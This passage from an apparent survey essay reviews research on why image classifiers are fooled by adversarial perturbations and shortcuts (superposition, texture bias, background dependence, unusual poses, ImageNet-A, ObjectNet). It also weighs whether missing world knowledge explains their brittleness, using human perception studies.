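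CLIP, a network trained to match pictures with captions, gave similar results. Salvatore and colleagues sampled pictures that CLIP matched to a caption such as "a photo of a bedroom" with a similarity of at least 0.6. The participation ratio was above 135,000 out of 150,528. It was just as high for the meaningless caption "kjdbfkw hsafj asjf gjkbg", so the size of the region does not depend on whether the caption means anything. But photographs usually reach a similarity of only about 0.3 with simple captions such as "an image of a cat", so the 0.6 threshold probably excludes most real photographs, and the sampled set is not quite the set of pictures that CLIP would normally match to the caption.

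These results do not establish that high dimensionality causes adversarial examples. Most of the robust networks became robust through adversarial training, which could shrink the regions and block attacks by separate mechanisms. The study did not vary dimensionality alone. A direct test would be to train a network to have smaller regions without showing it adversarial images, and measure whether its robust accuracy rose.

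Part of the correlation between distance and participation ratio comes from the sampling method. Each sample starts as random noise, which varies almost equally in all 3,072 directions. If the region is close, the search stops after a short move and the sample keeps nearly all of that variation, so a short distance almost automatically produces a high participation ratio. A network's probabilities also change continuously with the picture, so any picture inside the region can move slightly in every direction and stay inside. The region therefore has all 3,072 dimensions even in robust networks, and the participation ratio measures how evenly the samples spread across them.

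The comparison with photographs is also uneven. It compares every picture that a network would accept with only the photographs in a collection, although people would also recognise a cat in a drawing or a noisy picture. Standard networks still confidently assign noise from all over image space to ordinary classes, but this finding may be another description of the fragility that needs explaining. Salvatore and colleagues call smaller regions a likely prerequisite for robustness, which is a weaker claim than their statement that the regions are the fundamental reason for adversarial examples.

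### Features that share directions

A more recent explanation concerns how networks store what they have learned. A layer with 512 units can hold only 512 features in directions at right angles to one another. If it needs more, it can use directions that overlap slightly, an arrangement called superposition. ResNet-18, for example, distinguishes 1,000 ImageNet classes using a final layer of 512 values. If feature $i$ has strength $a_i$ and direction $v_i$, with each direction of length 1, the network's reading of feature $j$ is

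$$a_j + \sum_{i \ne j} a_i\, (v_j \cdot v_i)$$

The reading for one feature includes interference from every other active feature that overlaps with it. The total interference stays small in ordinary pictures because few features are active at once, but an attacker can activate many together. If 100 features unrelated to dogs each overlap with "dog" by 0.05, raising each of them by 0.1 adds 0.5 to the reading for "dog".

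Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, tested this in small artificial networks where they could calculate the best attack from the overlaps. Projected gradient descent found perturbations that pointed in almost exactly the calculated direction, with a cosine similarity of 0.92 to 0.97 (1 is a perfect match, and random directions score about 0). When the network had as many dimensions as classes, all 1,000 attempted attacks failed. The rate at which attacks transferred between separately trained networks ranged from 5%, when the networks had arranged their features differently, to 98%, when the training data had forced them into nearly the same arrangement.

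Stevinson and colleagues also trained vision transformers on CIFAR-10 with a narrow layer before the output. When that layer had only two dimensions for the ten classes, the overlaps between classes predicted how an attack would affect the classes other than the original and the target, with a correlation of 0.89. With ten dimensions, the correlation fell to 0.16. The two-dimensional network classified only 58.7% of unaltered images correctly, compared with 89.3% for the ten-dimensional one, so the mechanism was clearest in a network too inaccurate for practical use. Strong weight decay, a common technique that keeps weights small, produced a similar effect without a narrow layer. The researchers conclude that superposition is sufficient for adversarial examples but not necessary.

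Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, suggest that superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has units, may be the main cause of vulnerability to small input changes. In small networks that stored up to 100 features in 20 units, they varied the amount of superposition and found that vulnerability generally rose with it. They also found that adversarial training reduced superposition. Changing each factor and measuring the other gives better evidence of a cause than a correlation across trained networks, but the experiments cover only artificial networks.

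Gorton and Lewis had only indirect evidence for real networks. They trained sparse autoencoders, which approximate a network's activity as a combination of a few features, on several versions of ResNet-18. The autoencoders reproduced the activity of the more robust versions more accurately, as expected if those versions had less superposition. Nobody has a reliable way to change superposition alone in a full-size network, so Gorton and Lewis could not separate its effect on robustness from the other effects of adversarial training.

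### What the accounts imply for one-pixel attacks

Most of these explanations can be true together. In the cat and dog example, average brightness is a fragile feature, and the attack on it adds up thousands of small changes. Superposition describes how a network could store such features, and the large regions that Salvatore and colleagues measured could result from any of these mechanisms. Gorton and Lewis reinterpret the relabelling experiment, suggesting that a new network can learn from the perturbations because they activate overlapping combinations of useful features. Researchers disagree mainly about whether a large number of dimensions is enough to make networks fragile, and how often a perturbation contains real information about the new class.

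If networks relied only on features spread evenly over the picture, one-pixel attacks would almost never work. In the brightness example, turning one pixel from white to black lowers the average by about 0.001, a tenth of the typical lead, and could reverse the answer for at most about 1% of the cat pictures. But Su and colleagues succeeded on 23% to 35% of the original CIFAR-10 test images. The networks must therefore respond strongly to some local patterns, or many pictures must lie very close to a boundary, or both.

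The concentration argument gives no reason to expect one-pixel attacks. Shafahi and colleagues proved a separate bound for perturbations that change only a few values: if a class occupies no more than half the space, the share of its pictures at risk from changes to $k$ values is at least $1 - 2U_c\, e^{-k^2/n}$. For pictures with $n = 3{,}072$ values, this bound is above zero only when $k$ is at least 47, even if the class is spread evenly over all possible pictures ($U_c = 1$). Changing one pixel alters at most three values.

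*A Simple Explanation for the Existence of Adversarial Examples* (2019) argues that changing a few pixels can alter the answer as a natural result of dividing a space with many dimensions into a limited number of regions. If the boundary between regions is flat, for instance, moving far enough along almost any single coordinate will cross it. Ilyas and colleagues object that the argument leaves out how far the attacker must move. The crossing may require a pixel brighter than white or darker than black, so the argument applies to fairly robust networks as well as brittle ones.

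The size of a class's region is only indirectly relevant to one-pixel attacks, because a region can pass close to a picture and still miss all 1,024 of the three-dimensional slices that a one-pixel attacker can reach. But if smaller regions do make networks more robust, they should also help against sparse attacks. The five-pixel results fit this, since a network trained against L-infinity attacks resisted five-pixel attacks far better than the standard network did.

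If superposition causes the brittleness, a pixel change should mostly push a picture towards classes whose directions overlap with those of the features the change activates. Stevinson and colleagues found that similar classes, such as cats and dogs, tend to have similar directions. Su and colleagues could often get a cat classified as a dog by changing one pixel, but hardly ever as an automobile. The feature account also predicts this pattern, because similar animals share fragile features as well as visible ones.

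Repeating the relabelling experiment with one-pixel attacks could help settle whether the altered pixel carries a real feature. A new network would be trained on pictures that each have one altered pixel and a new label. If it then classified ordinary photographs better than chance, the altered pixels must have contained information about the new classes. If it learned nothing useful, the attacks more likely exploit blind spots in one network, as the perturbations that Nakkiran constructed do.

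## What image classifiers learn in place of world knowledge

A person who notices one bright pixel in a picture of a frog can blame a fault in the camera or the file. No label in CIFAR-10 or ImageNet supplies that explanation. It is part of world knowledge, which is what a viewer knows about objects, their settings, physical causes and pictures, beyond the link between pixels and labels. *Natural Adversarial Examples* (Hendrycks, Zhao and colleagues, 2019) describes mistakes that ImageNet networks made on unaltered photographs. One can divide world knowledge into four kinds, each of which would have helped with some of these mistakes.

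| Kind of knowledge | What a person knows | A network's mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Object structure: parts, shape, three dimensions | A jack-o'-lantern is a pumpkin with a carved face | A candle with no pumpkin in sight is a "jack-o'-lantern", with 99.94% confidence |
| Which surroundings are incidental | A monkey may sit on a leafy branch, but the branch is not part of it | Leafy branches suggest "capuchin monkey" |
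| Physical causes, including how cameras make pictures | Anything that blocks the light casts a shadow | A shadow is a "sundial" |
| What things are and do | A feeder holds food for hummingbirds | A feeder suggests "hummingbird" |

The kinds overlap, since a feeder is also part of a hummingbird's usual surroundings. Knowing how cameras make pictures includes knowing that closer objects look larger and that the edge of a photograph cuts off whatever is there.

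### What a label supplies

An ImageNet label identifies one of 1,000 classes, so it carries at most $\log_2 1000$, or about 10 bits of information. The labels for all 1.3 million training pictures come to about 13 million bits, or 1.6 megabytes. The colour values of a single 224 by 224 pixel photograph take up 1.2 million bits before compression. The label "cow" does not indicate where the cow is, what its parts are, or whether the grass is one of them.

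Training pictures contain a lot of information about shape and depth, but training rewards a network for using it only if it helps to predict the label, because the loss depends only on the probability the network assigns to the correct class. Suppose half of a collection's pictures show cows, and grass appears in 95% of the cow pictures and 5% of the others. The rule "grass means cow" is then right 95% of the time, and only the remaining 5% of pictures push the network towards a better rule. When the network already assigns a probability close to 1 to the correct class for a picture, the loss and its gradient are close to zero, so that picture has little further effect on the weights.

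### Shortcut learning

*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen et al., 2020) defines a shortcut as a decision rule that does well on standard tests but fails under more challenging conditions. The word also refers to the cue the rule relies on, such as grass for recognizing cows.

"Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks" describes a small network trained to tell stars from moons. In the training pictures, stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left, and moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did well on new pictures with the same arrangement, but its accuracy fell to chance when position no longer went with shape. At least three rules fitted the training pictures. The network could have used shape, position or the number of white pixels, because the moons were smaller. People would choose shape, but nothing in the training data favours it. The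 network's design also matters, because a convolutional network applies the same filters everywhere and so could not have used position in this way.

A shortcut does not lower accuracy on ordinary test images, because they usually come from the same source as the training images and contain the same cue. Overfitting does, because the network has learned details that apply only to its training images. Geirhos and colleagues describe a network that seemed to detect pneumonia in X-rays from several hospitals but did much worse on scans from new ones. It had learned to recognise the hospital, for example from a metal token on the scan, and some hospitals had more pneumonia patients than others.

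Adversarial examples have to be searched for, but failures of this kind occur without a search. When conditions change, often visibly, the network misclassifies many images at once. The two problems may still share a cause. Geirhos and colleagues regard adversarial examples as partly a result of shortcut learning, because the fragile features that Ilyas and colleagues found, like other shortcuts, predict the label in training and fail later.

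Most of the experiments on shortcuts date from 2018 and 2019. Much larger models have since done far better on several of the same tests, so the results describe what the networks of that time had learned.

### Texture and shape

A network that has learned the structure of objects should recognise a cat by its shape even when its fur looks wrong. Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018) tested this in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, using pictures whose shape and texture belonged to different classes. They used style transfer, which repaints one picture with the surface appearance of another, to give photographed objects from 16 categories the texture of something else, such as a cat with the skin of an elephant. All 1,280 pictures were made from objects and textures that the four networks in the study classified correctly when shown separately.

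Ten people saw each picture for a fraction of a second, followed by a noise pattern that limited further processing, and then chose one of the 16 categories. Among answers that matched either the shape or the texture, people's answers matched the shape 95.9% of the time, while the networks' answers mostly matched the texture.

| | Shape | Texture |
|---|---|---|
| People | 95.9% | 4.1% |
| AlexNet | 42.9% | 57.1% |
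| GoogLeNet | 31.2% | 68.8% |
| ResNet-50 | 22.1% | 77.9% |
| VGG-16 | 17.2% | 82.8% |

These percentages leave out answers that matched neither cue, and a substantial share of the pictures were hard for both people and networks. The test also has no correct answer in the usual sense. ImageNet contains no cats with elephant skin, and Geirhos and colleagues told participants that no choice was right or wrong. Style transfer covers the background with the new texture too, so the texture fills more of the picture than the shape does. The results show a large difference between people and networks, but not how often that difference causes errors on real photographs.

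Two further experiments suggest that the bias comes from the training pictures. The first used networks that can combine evidence from small patches but cannot relate the patches to one another. With patches of 9 by 9 pixels, such a network included the correct ImageNet class among its five best guesses 70.0% of the time, compared with 92.9% for an ordinary ResNet-50. A network can therefore get most ImageNet pictures right by this measure without using the overall shape of any object.

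Geirhos and colleagues repainted every ImageNet picture in the style of a randomly chosen painting, so that texture no longer predicted the class. They then tested networks on images that combined the shape of one class with the texture of another. A ResNet-50 trained on the repainted pictures chose shape in 81% of these conflicts, compared with 22% after normal training. Its accuracy on ordinary ImageNet photographs was only 60.2%, compared with 76.1% after normal training. Training on both kinds of picture and then on the originals alone gave 76.7%. The same network design can therefore learn to rely on shape if texture is useless in the training data. Some very large models now choose shape nearly as often as people do.

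A preference for shape brought some robustness. Training on both ordinary and repainted pictures reduced ResNet-50's errors on the corrupted photographs of ImageNet-C from 76.7% to 69.3% of AlexNet's. But the variety of the repainted pictures could also have helped, regardless of its effect on the network's use of shape. On the difficult natural photographs that Hendrycks and colleagues collected, training a similar network on repainted pictures raised accuracy only from 1.3% to 2.1%.

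### Surroundings

Beery, Van Horn and Perona (2018) gave the best-known example of dependence on background in *Recognition in Terra Incognita*. They ran photographs of cows through a commercial image-tagging service. It labelled cows in an alpine pasture "cow" with 99% confidence, but "cow" was not among its top five labels for two photographs of cows by the sea. Its labels for one of these included "water", "beach" and "seashore".

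Those three photographs only illustrate the effect. Beery and colleagues measured it with pictures from 20 camera traps (fixed cameras triggered by passing animals) in the American Southwest. They trained a network on 13,553 pictures from ten sites, then tested it on pictures taken at the same sites on other days and on pictures from nine new sites. The table shows its error rates.

| | Familiar sites | New sites |
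|---|---|---|
| Whole picture | 19.06% | 41.04% |
| Picture cropped to the animal | 8.14% | 19.56% |

Cropping out most of the background reduced the difference in error rate between familiar and new sites from 22 percentage points to 11, so the background probably caused part of the difference. But cropping also enlarges the animal, which would help even if the background did not matter. After cropping, the error rate was still more than twice as high at new sites, so other differences, such as lighting and camera angle, probably mattered too. Each site also had its own mix of species, and a network that recognised the site could have used that mix to guess the animal.

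Training on all the pictures from each site instead of a quarter of them raised accuracy on cropped pictures of animals at new sites only from 80.6% to 83.4%. Some of the pictures are also hard for people, because the animal is in the dark, blurred, far away or half hidden, and biologists often check the neighbouring frames before naming it. Researchers still use these photographs to test how well a model performs in an unfamiliar region, as in *WildIng* (2026).

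Rosenfeld, Zemel and Tsotsos (2018), in *The Elephant in the Room*, tested object detectors, which draw a box around each object in a picture and name it, so the results do not apply directly to classifiers. They cut an elephant out of one photograph and pasted it at various places in a picture of a living room. In some places the detector missed the elephant or called it a chair. Adding the elephant also changed the results for other objects, even ones that the elephant did not touch. The detector no longer found a cup and some books, and it called a chair a couch.

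They then slid pasted objects across 29 pictures and compared the detector's boxes for the original objects with and without the pasted one. By a fairly lenient measure, the boxes or their labels changed substantially at 20.6% of positions. The figure fell to 4.5% when they counted only positions where the pasted object covered none of the others. Most of the changes therefore occurred because the pasted object hid part of another, but it also occasionally changed the results for objects it didn't cover.

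People know that an elephant does not turn a chair into a couch, but the errors have several explanations that do not involve knowledge of elephants or rooms:

- The cut-out has abrupt edges unlike those in real photographs.
- The detector classifies each object from a rectangular region, which also contains background and parts of other objects. In one picture it called a partly hidden cat a zebra. When Rosenfeld and colleagues blanked out everything but the cat, the label became "cat", and when they then added noise outside the box, it became "dog".
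- Detectors discard boxes that overlap with a stronger one. If the pasted object removes one box, another can take its place, and the change can spread.

Copying an object to another place in the same picture also caused errors, so the errors do not require an unlikely combination of objects. In Quanta Magazine's *Machine Learning Confronts the Elephant in the Room*, Tsotsos suggests another cause, which is that these networks process a picture in a single pass, whereas a person who finds a scene confusing looks again at the confusing part. On this view, the detectors lacked a way to look again rather than knowledge of the world.

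Newer detectors still have a related weakness. *Can We Challenge Open-Vocabulary Object Detectors with Generated Content in Street Scenes?* (2025) tested models that search for whatever a written prompt describes. In one experiment, the researchers inserted computer-generated robots at random places on a road, and Grounding DINO consistently missed them in some parts of the picture. Detection depended more on an object's location than on what kind of object it was.

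### Unusual poses and viewpoints

Someone who knows the three-dimensional shape of a bus can recognise one lying on its side, even if they have never seen a bus in that position. Alcorn, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Strike (with) a Pose*, tested whether a network could do the same. They bought detailed computer models of 30 objects, including a school bus, a fire truck and a traffic light, and made pictures of them against a plain grey background. From ordinary angles, the Inception-v3 network classified 83.2% of the pictures correctly, slightly better than its accuracy on ImageNet photographs. When they rotated and placed the objects at random, the network's accuracy for the median object was only 3.09%.

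Small movements of an object could make the network misclassify it. Alcorn and colleagues started from random poses that the network classified correctly, changed one setting at a time and recorded the smallest change that caused an error. This was typically about 8 degrees for tipping the object forwards or backwards and about 10 degrees for turning it left or right. A sideways shift of two pixels could also cause an error.

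The 3.09% figure overstates the network's weakness in normal use. Random rotation was as likely to put a bus on its roof as on its wheels, and the distance varied so widely that many objects appeared small. The network's correct answers came mostly from objects close to the camera, and people might fail on some of the distant ones too. The plain background removed context that can help. ImageNet photographs mostly show objects in common poses, so the network had seen few unusual ones in training.

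Alcorn and colleagues also found that 99.9% of the poses that Inception-v3 misclassified with high confidence fooled AlexNet. This is weaker evidence of a shared flaw than it looks, because AlexNet misclassified 99.67% of random poses in another of their experiments.

Retraining provides the best evidence that the networks lacked three-dimensional knowledge. When Alcorn and colleagues added pictures of the 30 objects in difficult poses to AlexNet's training data, its error rate on random poses of those objects fell from 99.67% to 6.7%. On seven other objects from the same classes, the error rate fell only from 99.81% to 89.2%. The network had learned what the 30 objects look like from many angles, but little that applied to other objects of the same kind.

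This experiment is a borderline case between shortcut learning and adversarial attack, as *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) points out. Alcorn and colleagues searched for poses that would produce a chosen wrong answer, but they did not keep the changes small, and random poses were enough to produce most of the errors.

Real photographs give a fairer test, and *ObjectNet* (Barbu, Mayo and colleagues, 2019) collected 50,000 of them in 313 classes by paying people to photograph objects in their own homes. An app randomly assigned one of four rooms, one of 50 object rotations and one of three camera viewpoints, so a chair might lie on its back on a bathroom floor. This breaks the usual link between an object and its setting or pose. Knowing an object's structure and knowing which surroundings are incidental should both help a classifier recognize it.

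Barbu and colleagues tested six ImageNet networks published between 2012 and 2018 on the 113 classes that ObjectNet shares with ImageNet. The networks' accuracy was 40 to 45 percentage points lower on ObjectNet photographs than on ImageNet photographs. ResNet-152, for example, classified 29% of the ObjectNet photographs correctly. In a preliminary test with seven people, human accuracy was about 95%. The best large models later passed 80%.

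Training on some of the new photographs closed only part of the gap. Eight per class raised ResNet-152's accuracy from 29% to 39%, and 64 per class raised it to 50%. On 11 other collections, eight pictures per class had added about 37 points on average. But Barbu and colleagues retrained only the last layer, so the network could not learn new features for unfamiliar views.

The ObjectNet paper attributes most of the fall in accuracy to its three controls, because accuracy differed by about 15 points between the best and worst rooms, 20 between rotations and 15 between viewpoints. These figures are probably too high. The paper ranked the rooms separately for each class before averaging, and a class has only about 160 photographs, or 40 per room. With samples this small, the best room would score about ten points above the worst by chance, even if all four were equally easy. The overall fall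 does not depend on this ranking, but the share due to each control is uncertain.

Other differences between the collections may also have contributed. ImageNet's photographs are largely ones that people chose to share online, while ObjectNet's are phone pictures of objects people had at hand. A photograph taken in a real kitchen also shows other objects, and a network that named one of them would be marked wrong. Wrong labels are a less likely explanation, since the researchers checked every photograph and discarded about half. In other respects ObjectNet is easier, because its objects are mostly centred and fully visible.

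### Photographs chosen because a network failed

The mistakes in the table of four kinds come from ImageNet-A, a set of 7,500 photographs in 200 ImageNet classes. Hendrycks and colleagues did not alter any of the pictures but chose them because a network got them wrong. They did this in four steps:

1. They downloaded photographs whose users had tagged them with one of the 200 classes.
2. They ran two versions of ResNet-50 on ten crops of each photograph, and deleted it if either version classified any crop correctly or gave the correct class a probability above 15%.
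3. They limited how often any one confusion, such as Persian cat for lynx, could appear.
4. They looked through the remaining photographs and kept clear ones that showed a single class.

The dragonfly class began with 81,413 photographs. The network filter left 8,925, the limit on repeated confusions left 1,452, and the final set has 80.

Other standard networks of several designs and sizes classified only about 1% to 9% of the ImageNet-A photographs correctly, compared with roughly 90% of ordinary photographs of the same classes. Adding a component that helps a network relate distant parts of a picture raised one large network's accuracy by about ten percentage points. Adversarial training against faint changes barely helped, raising one network's accuracy from 1.3% to 2.7% while lowering its accuracy on ordinary photographs from 89.2% to 81.9%. The best large models have since reached about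 90% on ImageNet-A.

The low scores are a poor measure of how often networks fail in normal use, because the selection removed nearly every photograph that they classify correctly. Only one dragonfly photograph in nine passed the filter, and one in a thousand reached the final set. The scores do show that different networks make errors on the same photographs, which suggests that they learned similar cues from ImageNet.

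Selecting images that networks misclassify also tends to select images with wrong labels. If a user has tagged a damselfly as a dragonfly, any other answer from a network counts as an error, and the picture passes the filter. The final check by people was therefore essential, and any wrong labels that remained would make the networks look worse than they are.

Hendrycks and colleagues also found that small changes in a scene could change a network's label erratically. In successive pictures of a swimming alligator, networks labelled it a cliff, a lynx and a fox squirrel. A classifier receives each picture separately, so it cannot use the fact, which any person knows, that an animal stays the same animal from one moment to the next.

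### Small changes in framing

Srivastava, Ben-Yosef and Boix (2019), in *Minimal Images in Deep Neural Networks*, found that moving the edges of a photograph by one pixel often changes a network's answer, though it should not change what the picture shows. They classified every possible square window of a given size from 500 ImageNet photographs and compared the result for each window with the results for windows one pixel away, which differ only by a row or column of pixels at each end. They also tried making each window two pixels smaller.

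For almost one window in 50, at least one way of shrinking the window by two pixels changed ResNet's answer from right to wrong or from wrong to right, even when the window was 80% as wide as the photograph's shorter side. The rate was several times higher for windows a fifth as wide. About half of the changes corrected a wrong answer.

Some changes of this kind are unavoidable. If a classifier is right on some windows of a photograph and wrong on others, its answer must change between some neighbouring windows. For people, a "minimal image" is the smallest piece of a picture they can still recognise, and many fail when it is trimmed slightly. But human minimal images are small and tend to centre on meaningful parts, such as an eagle's head, while the networks' fragile windows could be large and could be mostly background.

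Srivastava and colleagues compared people with a network directly by showing people 40 pairs of image windows on which the network changed its answer. People's success rates differed by 14.5% on average between the two windows, while the network's confidence differed by 56%. The comparison favours people, because the researchers chose the pairs for the network's failures and gave people only ten broad categories to choose from. Even so, a person who knows what a dog looks like should recognise one almost as well when one edge of the picture moves by a pixel or two.

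The researchers had to stretch most windows to the size that the network accepts, but this does not explain the results, because windows that needed no resizing gave the same ones. A general sensitivity to an object's position does not explain them either. In a small CIFAR-10 network, Srivastava and colleagues enlarged the areas over which one layer takes the strongest response, which makes position matter less. After this change, moving a 12-pixel picture by one pixel against a black background changed the answer at about 10% of positions instead of 75%. Moving a 12-pixel window across a photograph still changed the answer at about 65% of positions. Unlike the picture, a moving window gains and loses pixels at its edges, and those few pixels were often enough to change the answer.

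## Does missing world knowledge explain the brittleness?

A popular explanation for these failures is that people understand what a picture shows and classifiers do not. Set out as an argument, it has three premises and a conclusion:

1. The changes that fool classifiers do not fool people.
2. People resist these changes because they use background knowledge about the world.
3. Classifiers lack that knowledge.
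4. The lack of knowledge therefore explains the brittleness, and supplying the knowledge would cure it.

The experiments on texture, surroundings and unusual poses support the third premise, at least for networks trained on ImageNet labels. The argument's other steps are weaker. Missing knowledge probably explains many errors on unaltered photographs, but there is much less evidence that it explains why one pixel or a faint perturbation can change a network's answer.

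### Who makes the argument

Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, comes close to giving this full explanation in *Why Deep-Learning AIs Are so Easy to Fool*, an October 2019 *Nature* feature republished by Portside. When a network labels a doctored picture of a lion "library", a person still sees a lion because their mental model of the animal (ears, tail, mane) lets them ignore incidental details. Bengio attributes this ability to "a deep understanding of the structure of the world".

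Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, made the same connection in a newspaper article on what she called the barrier of meaning. According to *Deep learning applied to computational mechanics* (2022), the lack of understanding "renders these programs susceptible to unexpected errors and undetectable attacks". *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts* (2023) makes the related argument that adversarial examples are a sign that networks often don't learn which features matter most or what causal role those features play.

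Other writers often cited for the argument claim less. In *Deep Learning*, Marcus (2018) lists ten weaknesses of the method and concludes that general intelligence will require other techniques as well. One of the ten is poor use of prior knowledge, and *The 30-Year Cycle In The AI Debate* (2018) quotes his complaint that researchers have "a very strong bias against including prior knowledge". But much of his evidence that networks learn superficial patterns comes from games and text. For example, a network that played Breakout well failed when the paddle was at a different height. Marcus also concedes that with infinite data and computation there might be little need for other techniques, so he does not treat built-in knowledge as the only possible solution.

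Lake, Ullman and colleagues (2016) argue in *Building Machines That Learn and Think Like People* that machines need causal models of the world, intuitive theories of physics and psychology, and the ability to build new ideas from familiar parts in order to learn and think as people do. A classifier could resist every one-pixel attack and still fall far short of human-like learning and thinking.

### Do the same changes fool people?

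The first premise is true by definition if the correct answer is whatever people say a picture shows. No change to the picture could then fool people, because whenever their answer changed, the correct answer would change too. *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans* (Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues, 2018) avoids this by taking the unaltered picture's label as correct and assuming that it stays correct after a small perturbation.

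The researchers designed each perturbation to fool ten networks at once, after blurring the networks' input roughly as the eye does. They limited its strength to 32/255, four times the usual limit for CIFAR-10. Thirty-eight people saw each picture for about 63 to 71 milliseconds, followed by flashing patterns, and chose between two classes such as "cat" and "dog". As a control, the researchers turned the perturbation upside down before adding it to the picture. The inverted perturbation was equally strong but changed the answers of two test networks on fewer than 1.5% of images.

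People made more errors with the perturbation the right way up than with the control. In a separate test, neither of the two available answers was correct. For example, people saw an airplane perturbed towards "dog" and had to choose between "cat" and "dog". Across this test, they chose the attacker's class more often than chance, so the perturbation did more than make the pictures harder to see.

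The effect on accuracy was small. Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023) report in *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* that errors rose by 4 to 9 percentage points, in what appear to be the same data. People given unlimited time were mostly not fooled, although in an untimed test with cats and dogs their error rate was 13.5%, compared with 8.9% for the control. The perturbation may have caused some of those extra errors by hiding useful parts of the animal.

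Veerabadran and colleagues then tried much fainter changes and let people look for as long as they liked. In one experiment, participants saw two versions of the same picture, one perturbed towards "cat" and the other towards "truck", and chose the one that looked more like a cat or, in other trials, more like a truck. Across this and three other pairs of classes, with changes of 2/255, people chose the version perturbed towards the named class 52% of the time. This is barely above chance, but with 389 participants the difference was statistically reliable. A network that the attack had not been designed for chose that version 85.3% of the time. When people named what a single picture showed, they made few errors even at 16/255.

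Human vision therefore responds slightly to the patterns that networks rely on, but not enough to change what people call the picture. In a direct comparison, people found perturbations designed with transformers more convincing than those designed with convolutional networks, possibly because the transformer perturbations contained more edges.

Researchers have also tested whether people can guess a network's mistakes. In *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, Zhou and Firestone (2019) mostly used patterns that look meaningless but that a network confidently labels, such as a golden blob labelled "bagel". When people chose between the network's label and a random alternative, they picked the network's label 74% of the time. When they chose from 48 labels, 88% of participants agreed with the network more often than chance.

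That 88% makes the agreement look much stronger than it was. Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020), in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, reanalysed the data and found that people chose the network's label for only about 10% of the images, compared with 2% by chance. None of the 335 participants agreed with the network on as many as half of them. By the original measure, 45% of participants would have counted as agreeing even if they had been blindfolded. Dujmović and colleagues then tested people with alternative labels that shared obvious features with the image. For an orange curve that the network labelled "volcano", the other options were "lighter", "missile" and "table lamp". Agreement fell to 28.5%, close to the 25% expected by chance. People were mostly guessing sensibly from colour and shape. Zhou and Firestone themselves doubt that anyone could see a gibbon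 in the altered panda.

Perturbations designed with robust networks affect people much more. Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023), in *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, attacked several versions of ResNet-50 and showed people the perturbed images for 200 milliseconds, with nine categories to choose from. Perturbations designed with an ordinary version had almost no effect on people, but those of the same Euclidean length designed with an adversarially trained version changed about 90% of their answers. When the perturbations targeted a particular category, people chose it about 60% of the time, compared with 11% by chance. Viewing times from 100 to 800 milliseconds made little difference, so the short viewing time does not explain the result.

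These changes were large. Their length of 30 is equivalent to moving every value in a 224 by 224 picture by about 20/255, five times the usual limit for pictures of that size. And if nearly everyone now sees a bird where there was a dog, the picture arguably shows a bird, which makes it an invalid adversarial image. The experiment shows that a fairly short path leads from one human category to another and that robust networks are good at finding it, but it doesn't show that people answer wrongly.

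The first premise therefore holds as a matter of degree for the faint perturbations that defeat ordinary networks, since people are much less susceptible to them than the networks are, but not immune.

### Does resisting a change take knowledge?

People could resist a faint perturbation without using any world knowledge, simply because they cannot see much of it. Zhou and Firestone point out that the eye has limited resolution and limited sensitivity to contrast, whereas a network receives every pixel value exactly. Elsayed and colleagues add that human vision is sharp only near the centre of gaze, so people may miss fine detail elsewhere in the picture.

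The results with hurried viewers suggest another possible cause of brittleness. In the networks that Elsayed and colleagues attacked, signals pass through the layers once, in one direction. The brain also has many connections running backwards and sideways, and a very brief view leaves little time to use them. These connections may make people robust when they have time to look, or people may be just as vulnerable with unlimited time, but only to attacks designed for a system with such connections. The experiment cannot distinguish these possibilities, and neither requires knowledge of cats or dogs. The backward connections could carry such knowledge, but they could also just clean up the image.

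A single bright pixel is different, because people can see it. A thought experiment shows how little they need to know in order to dismiss it. Suppose a viewer has learned to tell cats from ships only from labelled 32 by 32 pictures, and knows nothing about fur, hulls or water. The viewer does know one fact about cameras, which is that a pixel occasionally fails and takes a random colour. Let $v$ be the colour of the odd pixel, $r$ the other 1,023 pixels, $f$ the chance that the pixel is faulty, and $u$ the chance that a faulty pixel has exactly that colour, about one in 16.8 million. The evidence for "cat" over "ship" is then

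$$\frac{P(r \mid \text{cat})}{P(r \mid \text{ship})} \times \frac{(1-f)\,P(v \mid r, \text{cat}) + f u}{(1-f)\,P(v \mid r, \text{ship}) + f u}$$

The first fraction is the evidence from the rest of the picture, and the second is the effect of the odd pixel. Suppose the pixel's colour has a probability of $10^{-20}$ if the picture shows a cat and $10^{-17}$ if it shows a ship. A viewer who had never heard of faulty pixels would set $f$ to zero, and the pixel would multiply the odds in favour of "ship" by 1,000. If $f$ is one in a million, $fu$ is about $6 \times 10^{-14}$, far larger than either probability, so the second fraction is almost exactly 1 and the pixel changes the odds by less than 0.02%. The viewer still has to recognise a cat from the other 1,023 pixels, but ordinary classifiers can usually do that too.

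The fact about cameras is world knowledge, so the thought experiment does not fully refute the second premise. But knowing this one small fact is far from having a deep understanding of the structure of the world. The median filter applies much the same idea, and it contains no information about any kind of object.

Knowing that cameras can have faulty pixels does not help against every attack. An attacker could change a pixel to a colour that is plausible at that spot. A white dot on a black background could be a fault, a star or the glint of an eye, and telling which requires some knowledge of the scene. A faint change to the whole picture leaves every pixel value plausible, so allowing for faulty pixels does not help.

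Buckner (2020), in *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction*, raises a harder problem for the second premise. Some of the fragile features that networks use may be like lens flares, which the camera produces but which can still help with prediction. A person who knows about lenses would not mistake a flare for part of the object. But other fragile features may be real properties of objects that human vision cannot detect. If so, people ignore them because they cannot perceive them, and might well use them if they could.

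Zhou and Firestone describe a kind of knowledge that does seem to matter. People can see that a cloud looks like a dog without believing that it is one, but a standard classifier has to choose one of its labels for every picture. Buckner agrees that networks cannot distinguish between looking like something and being it. This helps explain why a network labels a golden blob "bagel", which may be the nearest match on its list. It does not explain why a network mislabels the altered panda, which looks only like a panda, when the correct label was available.

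### Knowledge without robustness

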